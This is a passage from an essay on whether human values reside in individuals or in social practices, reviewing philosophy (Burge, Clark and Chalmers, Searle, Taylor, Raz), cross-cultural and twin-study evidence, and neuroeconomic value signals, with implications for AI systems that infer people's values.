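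Philosophers still disagree about externalism in general. In *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, Gertler (2012) found no consensus and cited a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists. Sarah Sawyer overstated the agreement when she told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." Some philosophers accept externalism but reject the usual argument for it. In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) argues that Burge's Twin Earth argument fails but that Putnam's story can support a better one.

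### Notebooks and courts

Vera's country affects what her desire is about, but the desire is still hers and in her head. A bolder argument is that parts of a person's mind can be outside the body. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, start with players of the computer game Tetris, who turn falling shapes to see whether they will fit a gap. Imagining a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Making the turn with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, so players press it partly to think.

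Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. They contend that the notebook plays the part in Otto's life that memory plays in Inga's, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. A double of Otto whose notebook wrongly listed 51st Street would walk there instead, whereas in Burge's cases the two people behave identically.

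Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the entry count as a belief. Otto consults the notebook constantly, can easily get at the information, accepts it automatically, and endorsed it when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. They also suggest that another person, such as a spouse or an accountant, could play the notebook's part. A waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes might even hold what they call an "extended desire".

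Their argument approaches values only in the suggestion about the waiter, and it is weak there. Suppose Otto's notebook contained the line "I value honesty". Otto can use an address just by reading it, but this line would move him only if he already cared about being honest, or about living as he used to. The notebook can remind him of a value and may be excellent evidence of one, but he has to care about it himself. The notebook is also a poor example for the social view because it is one man's private record.

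In *The socially extended mind* (2013), Gallagher applies the argument to social practices and institutions. He calls legal systems, research practices and some cultural bodies "mental institutions" because people use them to do thinking that would not exist without them. The idea goes back to *Mental institutions* (2008), which traces it to the German philosopher Hegel's view that institutions are parts of the mind that people have made external.

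In Gallagher's main example, Alexis has to judge whether a claim is legitimate. In one version, she weighs the evidence by her own sense of fairness. In another, experts tell her which questions to consider. In a third, they also give her the possible answers and rules for choosing among them. As the experts supply more, Alexis has less to work out, and the legal system does some of the thinking. Gallagher holds that her thinking extends beyond her head even when she uses her own sense of fairness, because other people have given her the evidence and set the task.

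Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that arguments of this kind confuse causation with constitution. Air makes thinking possible but isn't part of it, and a notebook or a court may likewise help someone think without being part of the thinking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, defenders of the extended mind know this distinction, so the fairer objection is that their arguments show only a causal link. Adams and Aizawa also argue that marks in a notebook mean something only because someone interprets them, whereas a belief has meaning without an interpreter.

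Gallagher accepts that some influences on thinking are only causes of it, not parts of it. He cites a study in which judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then more again after they had eaten. Later researchers suspect that the order of the cases explains much of this pattern, but the example still illustrates his point. Hunger may affect a verdict, but unlike the rules of evidence, it is not part of what makes the verdict a legal judgement. Gallagher proposes that a factor is part of the thinking if people could not think in the same way without it, and otherwise is only a cause.

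The test is too permissive. Nobody can think without air, so air would pass it. Gallagher's point about the verdict is more convincing, but it supports a different conclusion. Rules of evidence make Alexis's decision a *legal judgement*, just as the sun makes a burn a sunburn. This explains what kind of decision she made without showing that part of her deciding happened outside her. *The Devil's in the details*, a reply to Gallagher, argues that whether treating institutions as extensions of the mind is fruitful depends on the details of how the components connect in each case.

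Even if Gallagher is right about thinking, valuing is different, because Alexis can apply every rule correctly and still consider the outcome unjust. An observer learns something about what she values from the version in which she uses her own sense of fairness, but the version in which experts supply the answers and rules may reveal only what the people who wrote the rules thought worth protecting.

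### Goods that need a practice

When a patient signs a consent form, she permits a surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle explained such cases by distinguishing brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, from institutional facts, such as a person being married or a piece of paper being money. Institutional facts depend on people collectively accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a hospital, for example, a signature counts as consent. This rule makes a new kind of act possible, as the rules of chess do, whereas a speed limit only regulates driving, which people were already doing.

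Searle's account shows that fair trials, promotion on merit and faithful marriages can exist only where people accept the right rules, but it leaves open how much people need in order to value these things. People can value something before the practice exists. Campaigners wanted votes for women before any country allowed women to vote in national elections. They could want this because they knew what voting was, so they depended on an existing practice, though not on the one they valued.

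Searle thought his account kept values and all other attitudes within individuals. *Economic cognitive institutions* quotes him as insisting that "all mental reality is in the minds of individuals". He thought each member of a group can have attitudes of the form "we intend" and "we accept", and that creating a court requires no mental states beyond these. The passage adds that his claim is compatible with content externalism, although he thought externalism false. An individualist can accept all of Searle's institutional facts and still hold that valuing is something individuals do.

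Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, went further in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). He criticised political scientists for describing a society by measuring its members' attitudes and adding up the results. Taylor argued that this method leaves out "intersubjective meanings", the ideas that are built into a practice and that people need in order to take part in it. His example was negotiation. Two sides in a wage dispute may disagree about every term, but both treat themselves as separate parties with their own interests, who may bargain, break off and come back. Taylor contrasted them with people in a traditional Japanese village who made decisions by unanimous agreement. If the village split into two bargaining camps, it would already have lost what its members were trying to preserve. The villagers could not negotiate as the two sides in a wage dispute do merely by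 changing their opinions.

Taylor concluded that such meanings are in the practices and not only in people's minds. His point about method is easy to accept, since a survey that asked the villagers whether they preferred a tough or a flexible negotiator would get answers that badly misdescribed how they lived. His conclusion about where meanings are is harder to assess, because an individualist will say that a practice consists of many people's habits, skills and expectations, all of which are in their brains. Taylor's defenders can grant this, provided the individualist also counts what people do together. What one villager's gesture of agreement means then depends on her neighbours' habits, which rules out the strong individualist view that her values depend only on what is inside her. A moderate individualist can still say that the neighbours' habits determine what she is taking part in,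 and that her own mind determines how much she cares about it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz probably gave the most careful account of how far values depend on practices in his lectures *The Practice of Value*, delivered in 2001 and published in 2003. Raz held that some values exist only if there are, or have been, social practices that sustain them. Opera is one of his examples. Before people developed it, there was no such thing as excellence in opera. Raz thought the same of chess and of particular kinds of intimate friendship. People learn what is good about such things largely by taking part, or by learning from others who do, and much of what they learn is never stated as an explicit rule.

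Raz also limited the claim that values depend on social practices. He exempted pleasures of the senses, the beauty of natural things such as sunsets, the value of people themselves, and many values, including freedom, that matter because they enable people to pursue other values. He thought that a value survives the end of its practice. If everybody stopped singing opera and forgot how to listen to it, on his view its excellence would remain, but people would have lost their access to it. He held that such values need a practice to come into existence and that people need one to know them, but not that something is valuable whenever people currently approve of it.

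These limits divide the value of consent into two parts. A patient's interest in not having strangers handle her body against her will seems to belong with the value of people, since hospital procedure doesn't create it. The signed form, the right to withdraw halfway through and a relative's authority to decide for an unconscious patient depend on a practice. Vera may care about both parts without distinguishing them.

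### How people can criticise a practice

Raz held that a practice can be wrong about values even if practices create them. Otherwise, Thea's country would have its kind of consent and Vera's another, and nobody could call either defective. Raz could take this view because a practice can supply a standard that its members fail to meet. Opera lovers, for example, think many operas are poor. A hospital in Thea's country that explained examinations only in Latin would violate its own rule, since silence there counts as consent only after a *proper* explanation. Benjamin Lay's attack on Quaker slaveholders relied partly on such a standard, because he appealed to a faith they professed.

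Criticism from within has a limit. Suppose Thea's hospital follows the rule to the letter and explains everything clearly, but many patients stay silent because they are frightened of doctors. A critic needs a standard that does not come from the rule, and Raz's exemptions provide one. If a doctor examines a frightened woman against her will, she has suffered something bad, whatever her country calls consent. The critic may also appeal to other practices. If courts in Thea's country refuse to treat a frightened witness's silence as agreement, the critic can ask why hospitals should be different.

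With this answer, defenders of the social view can explain how people criticise a practice, but only by admitting that some values do not depend on that practice and, in Raz's case, that a few do not depend on practices at all. This admission is hard to reconcile with the strong social view, on which values belong primarily to practices and institutions. It is compatible with the moderate view, on which facts about values depend only *partly* on what people share. A strict defender might hold that even respect for persons is the product of some very widespread practice, but would still have to explain why a group that lacked the practice would be doing wrong to its victims. The practices of other groups do not seem to explain this.

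### Which arguments bear on meaning and which on existence

Putnam's example of the trees and Burge's example of the patient concern the meaning of values. They support the claim that what a person wants, when she wants consent or due process, can depend on how other people use the word. They do not show that anything is worth wanting, and they apply only where the person is willing to be corrected. Searle and Raz explain how the things people value, such as fair trials and good operas, come to exist. Taylor's argument concerns both meaning and existence, since a villager without the practice of negotiation cannot negotiate and would need a good deal of explanation to understand what negotiators are trying to win. The extended mind argument concerns neither, since at most it shows where people do some of their thinking.

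A system can misunderstand what a word means or wrongly assume that the practice the word names still exists, and it can make either mistake without the other. If it learned what "consent" covers from Thea's country, it would pursue the wrong thing on Vera's behalf. The second mistake could occur if a government kept the word "trial" but let officials decide every verdict in advance. A system could then know exactly what Vera means by a fair trial and keep arranging hearings for her in courts that can no longer give her one.

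## Checking how far societies form what people value

Burge's argument concerns the content of Vera's desire about consent, not what caused her to care about it. Social scientists can investigate those causes with surveys, experiments and census records.

Economists long avoided the question by taking people's preferences as given. Preferences are endogenous when the social arrangements under study produce or change them. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed the evidence that markets, firms and other economic institutions have this effect. He used "preferences" to mean any lasting attribute of a person that helps explain their behavior, including values as well as tastes.

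### How an institution could change a preference

A higher wage may get people to work longer without changing what they care about. Bowles therefore distinguished a response to incentives from a change in preferences. If an institution has changed people's preferences, they will also behave differently in situations it does not govern. For example, a saleswoman who competes for commission all week might start competing with her friends at weekends.

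Bowles described five ways economic institutions might affect preferences. They frame choices, so that people may feel entitled to a service when taxes pay for it but compare its price with that of other goods when a shop sells it. They offer external rewards, which can change people's interest in doing something for its own sake. They affect who deals with whom and how often, and so which norms survive. They set the tasks that fill people's days and influence how children and newcomers learn values.

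Some of these changes may be quick. In a 1965 study that Bowles cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and reported that under four hours of this work changed their attitudes on subjects nobody had mentioned, including the individual's place in society. However, these attitudes may not be values, because values have to last and attitudes that change this quickly may change back just as fast.

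Bowles also built a model in which a trait can remain common even though it pays badly. Suppose that everyone is either honest or opportunistic, and that a fraction *p* of people are honest. The young copy their elders partly for being successful and partly for being numerous. The population settles where the two influences balance:

*ασ*(*p* − *k*) / (1 − *α*) = *b*(opportunistic) − *b*(honest)

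Here *α* is the weight of conformity relative to success, *σ* is the strength of the pull towards the majority, *k* is the value of *p* at which that pull favours neither trait, and *b* is the average payoff to each type.

In a made-up example with *α* = 0.5, *σ* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the left side is *p* − 0.5. Opportunists do better when there are more honest people to exploit, so the example sets their advantage at 2*p* − 1.3. The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.8, so 80 per cent of people are honest even though opportunists earn more. If people copied only success, the honest share would be 65 per cent. With conformity at its original weight, if a new market brings in strangers, which makes cheats harder to trace and raises their advantage by 0.1, the honest share falls from 80 to 70 per cent, although nobody has set out to change anyone's values.

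The model shows how institutions could form values, but it doesn't establish that they do. Bowles conceded that few of his five effects had evidence that would "convince a confirmed skeptic".

### Comparing people from different societies

Some of the best-known evidence since then comes from bargaining games. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three such games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. In the simplest, the Dictator Game, one player receives a day's local wage and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who cannot change the split. A player who cared only about money would give nothing.

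The researchers measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of their calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The share was zero among the Hadza and 100 per cent in Missouri. Average gifts in the Dictator Game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money across the populations, and people in communities that bought more of their food gave more. Each additional 20 percentage points of calories bought was associated with a gift about 3.4 points larger, after adjustment for religion, age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. Across the 15 population averages, the correlation between market involvement and gifts was 0.72. Offers also rose with market involvement in the other two games, in which another player could punish a low offer.

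Two populations in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga, bought little of their food but made fairly generous offers, so markets cannot be the only source of fairness towards strangers. Muslims and Christians also made higher offers in some comparisons, but this result is shaky because nearly everyone in the sample belonged to one of the two religions, and the difference disappeared once Henrich and colleagues controlled for continent.

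These communities were not assigned to markets at random, and traders may prefer to do business where people already treat strangers fairly. Henrich and colleagues suggested that fairness norms and markets helped each other spread. They also checked whether people made fair offers only because they feared punishment. Adding each population's willingness to punish to the analysis did not change the link with markets, and in the Dictator Game nobody can punish. This makes it more likely that players had internalised a norm, though some may still have worried about what the experimenter thought of them.

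An experiment in *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter 2005) seems to show the opposite. People showed less concern for others in more anonymous settings, and competing in a market made them more opportunistic. This finding and the earlier one could both be right. Years of buying from strangers may teach people to treat strangers fairly, while competing against someone gives them an immediate reason not to.

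Comparisons between societies also make it hard to isolate the effect of culture, because laws, wages and childcare differ too. In 2009, the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli tried to avoid this problem by using the 1970 census to study 6,774 American-born married women aged 30 to 40 with immigrant fathers. All the women lived in the United States, so if their behaviour resembled behaviour in their fathers' countries, their families had probably passed something on.

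The daughters' work and family size resembled those of women in their father's country. For each additional child that women typically had in that country around 1950, the daughters had about 0.22 more children. Where the share of women in the labour force had been 10 percentage points higher, the daughters worked about 0.7 hours more a week. These figures account for the education of the daughters and their husbands.

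Of the two results, only the link with fertility has held up well. Gay (2023), in *Culture*, rebuilt the original sample almost exactly and got similar estimates, then repeated the analysis on two other samples from the same census. The link with fertility was somewhat weaker there, at 0.16 or 0.17 children, but still clear. The link with work fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 hours and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When Gay pooled the three samples, the link with work was about 0.45 hours and statistically significant, so there may be a real effect that the original sample exaggerated. Without the women of Mexican descent, however, the fertility estimate in the rebuilt sample dropped from 0.23 to 0.13 and was too imprecise to rule out zero.

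Immigrant parents pass on genes and money as well as customs, and people who emigrate differ from those who stay. Family size also isn't a value. A woman may have four children because she values a large family, or because her mother lives next door and can look after the children.

Changes over time help to rule out genes as an explanation, since a population's genes change very little in 40 years. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved apart on 27 of 40 questions, most of all on tolerance and obedience. When the survey first reached Australia, 39 per cent of respondents there named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32 per cent in Pakistan. By the latest surveys, the figure had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia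 and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Something in people's circumstances must have changed their answers, but the survey cannot isolate what. Countries with similar incomes per head tended to have similar values throughout, and neighbouring countries have grown more alike.

### Comparing people within one society

People from the same country differ more in their values than one might expect if societies form values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large sets of survey data, one from students and teachers in 67 countries and two from representative samples in 19 and 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refuted strong claims that culture determines values. According to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities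 in Human Value Instantiation*, the country people came from accounted on average for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation between individuals. Conformity was the only kind of value for which the pattern of answers looked like something that members of a culture share.

A more recent survey of psychotherapists in 12 European countries, *Burnout among psychotherapists*, reports a similar pattern. It adds only a little evidence, because people who trained for the same profession may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are.

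These results are easier to reconcile with the growing gap between Australia and Pakistan because the questions differed. Fischer and Schwartz studied general priorities, whereas the widest gaps in the World Values Survey concern particular conduct, such as divorce. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but gave less support to equality between men and women. In their own study, they asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which various values mattered. The typical examples differed between countries, yet a second group of 677 people could match examples to the right values, even when only people from another country had thought of them. Society may therefore have more influence on which acts people connect with a value than on how important they say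 the value is. A system could not infer a person's views on women's pay just from her high rating of equality.

People also give different answers at different times. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers 10,860 people over 11 years. Between 45 and 59 per cent of the variation in their answers came from differences between people, and the rest came from changes in each person's answers over time. Conformity was the most stable value and hedonism the least stable. Careless or inconsistent answering probably explains some of these changes, so the figures may exaggerate how much people's values change.

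### What twin studies measure

Part of the difference between compatriots goes with their genes. Twin studies estimate heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genetic variants that differ between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should be genetic. The simplest estimate is:

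heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose that scores for respecting tradition correlate at 0.5 between identical twins and at 0.3 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.4. The twins' shared home accounts for another 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 comes from experiences they don't share and from measurement error. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the heritability estimate will include some of the effects of that treatment.

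Twin studies have found genetic influence on values and social attitudes. In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing reported that genes substantially influenced Americans' political attitudes but had less influence on which party they identified with. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, note that, in twin studies, values and personality share some of their genetic variation. They also examined genes directly, using a score that combines many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. The score was related to people's whole pattern of value priorities, which suggests that some genes affect values through temperament.

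A heritability of 0.4 does not mean that 40 per cent of a person's respect for tradition came from genes, or that society could not change it. The philosopher Ned Block gave the example of earrings in 1950s America, when women wore them and men did not. Wearing earrings was highly heritable because it went with having two X chromosomes. But custom created that link, and when men began to wear earrings too, the heritability fell, though no one's genes had changed.

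### What everyone absorbs alike

Heritability and the share of variation that lies between countries both measure differences between people, so neither reflects an influence that affects everyone equally. In a hypothetical example, two countries have five inhabitants each, who rate the importance of honesty from 0 to 10. Schools and families in both countries teach honesty, which raises every rating by 5 points. The last two columns show the ratings the same people would have given without this teaching.

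| Person | Country A | Country B | A without the teaching | B without the teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

With the teaching, the variance within each country is 2. The country averages are each half a point from the overall average of 7.5, so the variance between countries is 0.25. Country therefore accounts for 0.25 out of 2.25, or 11 per cent of the variation, which is within the range that Hanel and colleagues give. Without the teaching, the share is the same. A researcher who had only the first two columns might conclude that society matters little, even though it supplied most of the average rating in both countries.

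The same reasoning applies to genes. A liking for sweet things that everyone inherits adds nothing to heritability, because it does not make people differ. Fischer and Schwartz found that people everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others. An evolutionary account such as Heylighen's could explain this agreement by inherited needs that everyone shares. But the agreement could also come from upbringing, since everyone grows up depending on other people who teach them and expect things of them. The agreement alone does not favour either explanation, and no researcher can raise children outside society to test them.

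The Dictator Game results illustrate how society can matter a great deal for averages but little for predicting individuals. Market involvement accounted for 52 per cent of the variation between the 15 population averages. But when Henrich and colleagues tried to predict each person's gift, market involvement and all their other measures together explained only 10 per cent of the variation. Fischer and Schwartz are right that a person's country is a poor guide to their priorities, but this does not show that society played only a small part in forming those priorities.

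### An argument about causes

Alignment researchers have argued over the same question. The theory of appropriateness explains behaviour by what people have learned is fitting in a given situation. In an online forum exchange, one of its authors wrote that in this theory personal values are "caused by social conventions, norms, and institutions". A critic wanted to add biology to the list, including how genes interact with the environment as a person develops. The critic's example was fetal alcohol syndrome, which can make someone unusually ill-tempered even though no society has a norm that people with the syndrome should be angry.

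The author accepted that the syndrome affects how people regulate their emotions, but replied that the theory is a formal model with no clear way to represent such effects, and that models should be judged by their usefulness. This is a reasonable defence of leaving biology out of a model, but the critic's list is a better account of where values come from, and the twin studies support it.

The theory's author also argued that people find it very hard to tell which of their values hold across cultures and which are specific to their own, because their society punishes violations of both in the same way. If so, a designer cannot separate the two by asking people which of their values feel most important. The author raised this as an objection to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, since anyone trying to implement it would have to judge, from within their own culture, where human values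 agree.

Neither participant's list of causes would settle the dispute between the individualist and social views, which is about what values consist in.

### What a recorded choice measures

The main lesson for a designer is that the choices people make under an institution partly reflect that institution. Henrich and colleagues similarly warned against treating their field's experiments in industrial societies as direct evidence about human nature, since the results also reflect those societies' norms for dealing with strangers.

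Suppose a company trains an AI system on records from an anonymous online auction. Many sellers leave out defects that the rules do not require them to mention, and the system infers that they care little about honesty. Some of these sellers would never hide a fault from a neighbour, but the records cannot show this because every recorded sale took place under the same rules.

The designer could apply Bowles's test and observe the same sellers in a setting where they know the buyers. If they hide defects there too, the auction may have changed what they value, or they may have been dishonest before they joined it. Records from before they joined would help distinguish these explanations. If they disclose defects to people they know, the system has learned how they respond to the auction and wrongly treats that response as a lasting trait. Bowles thought that choices shaped by how a market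 frames them might later become habits outside it, but he knew of no evidence that this happens. Until the designer has such evidence, it is safer to assume that the records describe how these sellers behave in this auction, and that the records may predict their behavior poorly once the company changes the rules.

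## Using brain measurements as evidence

The auction records show what sellers did under one set of rules. A strong individualist might hope to observe the sellers' values more directly by measuring what happens in their brains before they act. Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains produce choices, has the most developed methods for this. Its researchers have mostly studied wants for things like juice, snacks and money, and it is uncertain how well their methods apply to lasting values such as honesty.

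### How researchers find a value signal

Because no instrument measures wanting directly, researchers infer how much an animal wants each option from its choices. They then look for brain activity that rises and falls with that estimate, and they call such activity a subjective value signal.

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in monkeys that were choosing between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, fired according to the value of the offer, regardless of what the monkey saw or which movement it had to make (Stott and Redish, *Representations of Value in the Brain*, 2015).

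Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, estimated such values by fitting a curve to a monkey's choices. Without a term for the order of the offers, the curve is:

probability of choosing B = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*q*B / *q*A))

Here *q*A and *q*B are the amounts on offer, and Φ turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 0.5. The monkey is therefore indifferent when the expression in brackets equals zero, which happens when *q*B / *q*A = exp(−*a*₀ / *a*₁). If *a*₀ is −2.2 and *a*₁ is 2, that ratio is about 3. *a*₁ also measures how consistent the monkey is, and a low *a*₁ means the monkey often picks the offer that is worth less to it.

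Researchers use choices to identify the signal, so faults in those choices can affect it. A signal identified from the auction sales might track only what sellers want under the auction's rules, so researchers would have to check the signal too against the sellers' behaviour elsewhere.

Researchers seldom record single neurons in people. They usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen and so reflects the activity of large groups of neurons with a delay of several seconds. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, review studies in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum rose with the value people placed on money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is on the lower inner surface of the front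 of the brain, and the striatum lies deeper. In one study, brain activity tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

Many researchers concluded that the brain has a common currency, meaning that its activity represents the value of every option on a single scale. If they are right, brain scans might one day be used to recover something like the utility function that Armstrong hoped to build from people's thoughts.

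### A signal that measures surprise

Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, seem to carry a different signal. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out the standard model, in which an animal learns from the difference between what it gets and what it expected:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

The prediction error, δ, depends on the reward just received, *r*, the value *V*(*s*) that the animal expected from the situation it has just left, and the value *V*(*s*′) that it expects from the new one. The number γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards.

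Suppose a light comes on, a monkey gets juice with a reward value of 1, and no further reward follows. The first time, the monkey expects nothing, so with γ at 0.98 the error is 1 + 0.98 × 0 − 0 = 1. If its expectation rises by a tenth of the error, *V*(*s*) becomes 0.1 and the next juice produces an error of 0.9. After many repetitions, *V*(*s*) reaches 1 and the juice produces no error. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is −1.

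In Zhu's simulation, the light came ten time steps before the juice. By the 300th trial, the error had moved from the juice to the light, where it was 0.82, or 0.98 to the power of ten. Dopamine neurons behave similarly. They fire in a burst when a reward is unexpected, later fire at the cue instead, and fall below their normal rate when an expected reward does not come.

A monkey may want its three-hundredth sip of juice as much as its first, but only the first produces a prediction error, because the monkey later learns to expect the juice. Dopamine activity tracks this error, so it is a poor measure of how much an animal values what it gets. A machine that tried to maximise dopamine activity in people would have to keep surprising them.

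### Whether the brain has a common currency

Value-related activity appears in so many parts of the brain that it is hard to say which of it, if any, is the common currency. Stott and Redish note that researchers have found it even in the visual cortex, where it may only direct attention towards useful things. They also consider whether the brain contains several decision-making systems that calculate value differently. If it does, the signals could conflict, and a designer would have to decide which to rely on.

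In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned whether the brain ordinarily uses economic value to choose. They proposed that animals might learn directly what to do in each situation, without first scoring the options. Brain activity that merely accompanies such choices could still look like a value signal.

Walasek and Brown describe a simple rule that could make brain activity correlate with expected value even if the chooser never calculates it. The chooser finds the attribute on which the options differ most and takes the option that is better on it. Offered a 60 per cent chance of £10 or a 50 per cent chance of £40, someone using this rule decides by the money alone and takes the second bet, which also has the higher expected value (£20 against £6). Critics reply that the rule works only when the options share attributes, and people often choose between things as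 different as a meal and a concert.

Researchers have tried to go beyond correlation by interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex, and the results conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, used light to silence the middle part of the region in six rats that were choosing between flavours of food pellet. The ratio at which the rats were indifferent between flavours moved by 0.3 per cent, while the experiment could detect a shift of about 10 per cent. The silencing itself worked, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task. The group had earlier silenced the outer part of the region, also without effect.

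In mice, however, silencing the region made choices erratic, because the animals fell back on habits such as licking on the same side. Ballesta and colleagues found that a weak electric current made two monkeys less consistent in choosing between juices but did not change the juices' relative value. The current had this effect only when applied during the second of two offers, when the monkey could compare them. The experiments differ in species and method, and perhaps a well-trained animal can make familiar choices without the region.

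Evidence from people with brain damage suggests that the neighbouring ventromedial region helps with choice but is not essential to it. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes a patient known as EVR, who would spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere and still fail to choose one. In group studies, though, patients' preferences varied more than other people's but remained coherent, in that a patient who preferred A to B and B to C would generally prefer A to C.

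According to a rival theory, the orbitofrontal cortex represents an animal's situation, of which value is only one part. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, explains that this theory accounts well for some of the lesion evidence. Monkeys with damage to the region can learn which objects lead to which foods, but after eating their fill of one food, they keep choosing the object that leads to it. However, monkeys with extensive damage can still keep track of a hidden strategy, which counts against the rival theory. Barack considers the debate open.

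Even if the region does compare values, juices and pellets are all food, and a scale that covers them may not cover fairness and safety. Walasek and Brown argue that no universal scale exists, and that people compare options only with respect to some more specific value. Suppose a university must choose between two candidates. One scores 62 for research and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. The university can tell who is better at each, but on Walasek and Brown's view, nothing determines how many research points a teaching point is worth.

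If each value only ranks the options, following the majority of the values can lead in a circle. Walasek and Brown give an example with three flats:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Best | Second | Worst |
| Rent | Worst | Best | Second |
| Size | Second | Worst | Best |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on size and rent. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to give each flat a higher score than itself.

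The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some trade-offs are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown answer that she could decide this by a simple rule, without weighing the infection against the risk. But she would presumably hesitate if the infection were mild and the risk were one in three, and a rule that accounted for both would look a lot like weighing. People can probably make rough trade-offs between some values, but that is far from having a scale so precise that a designer could use a brain scan to determine how much honesty a person would give up for kindness.

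### Forecasting a crowd from a small sample

Brain activity can sometimes forecast what other people will choose, even when the scanned people's own choices do not. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to give money to documentary projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, forecast which projects would reach their funding targets weeks later, but the participants' choices did not. A second study had the same result.

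In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) investigated why this happens. They reused scans from two earlier experiments and recruited much larger groups online to judge the same items. In the film experiment, people in the scanner decided whether to fund each project with real money, while people online compared projects in pairs and chose the one they preferred. In the video experiment, people in the scanner could skip the rest of a video after a few seconds, while people online watched the first 15 seconds and said whether they wanted to continue.

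| | Film projects | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned (and analysed) | 37 (32) | 40 (33) |
| People in the online market | 2,956 | 992 |
| Items judged | 36 | 32 |
| Coefficient for the scanned group's own choices | 0.32, not significant | −0.07, not significant |
| Coefficient for accumbens activity | 0.66, significant | 0.51, significant |
| Variation in the crowd's choices that the group's choices explained | 10% | 0.5% |
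| Variation that brain activity explained | 25% | 22% |

The coefficients show how many standard deviations an item's online popularity rose for each standard deviation increase in the measure. The brain figures in the last row also include activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which did not significantly forecast the crowd's choices in either experiment.

Genevsky and colleagues explain the results by dividing the value of an option to a person into two parts:

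value to this person = part that people share + part peculiar to this person

They suggest that the accumbens reflects a quick emotional reaction that people largely share, and that the medial prefrontal cortex then brings in more personal considerations. Accumbens responses to the items correlated significantly across the people scanned, but medial prefrontal responses did not.

They also divided each online group into quarters by how closely its members resembled the scanned group in characteristics such as age, education and employment. In the film experiment, the scanned group's choices did forecast those of the most similar quarter (coefficient 0.44) but not those of the least similar quarter (0.28). Accumbens activity forecast the choices of both quarters, with almost the same coefficients (0.61 and 0.64). In the video experiment, accumbens activity again forecast the choices of both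 quarters, while the scanned group's choices forecast neither.

These are good results for such small groups, but brain activity left about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The scans also came from studies that had already reported successful forecasts, so a new experiment with new items would be a stronger test.

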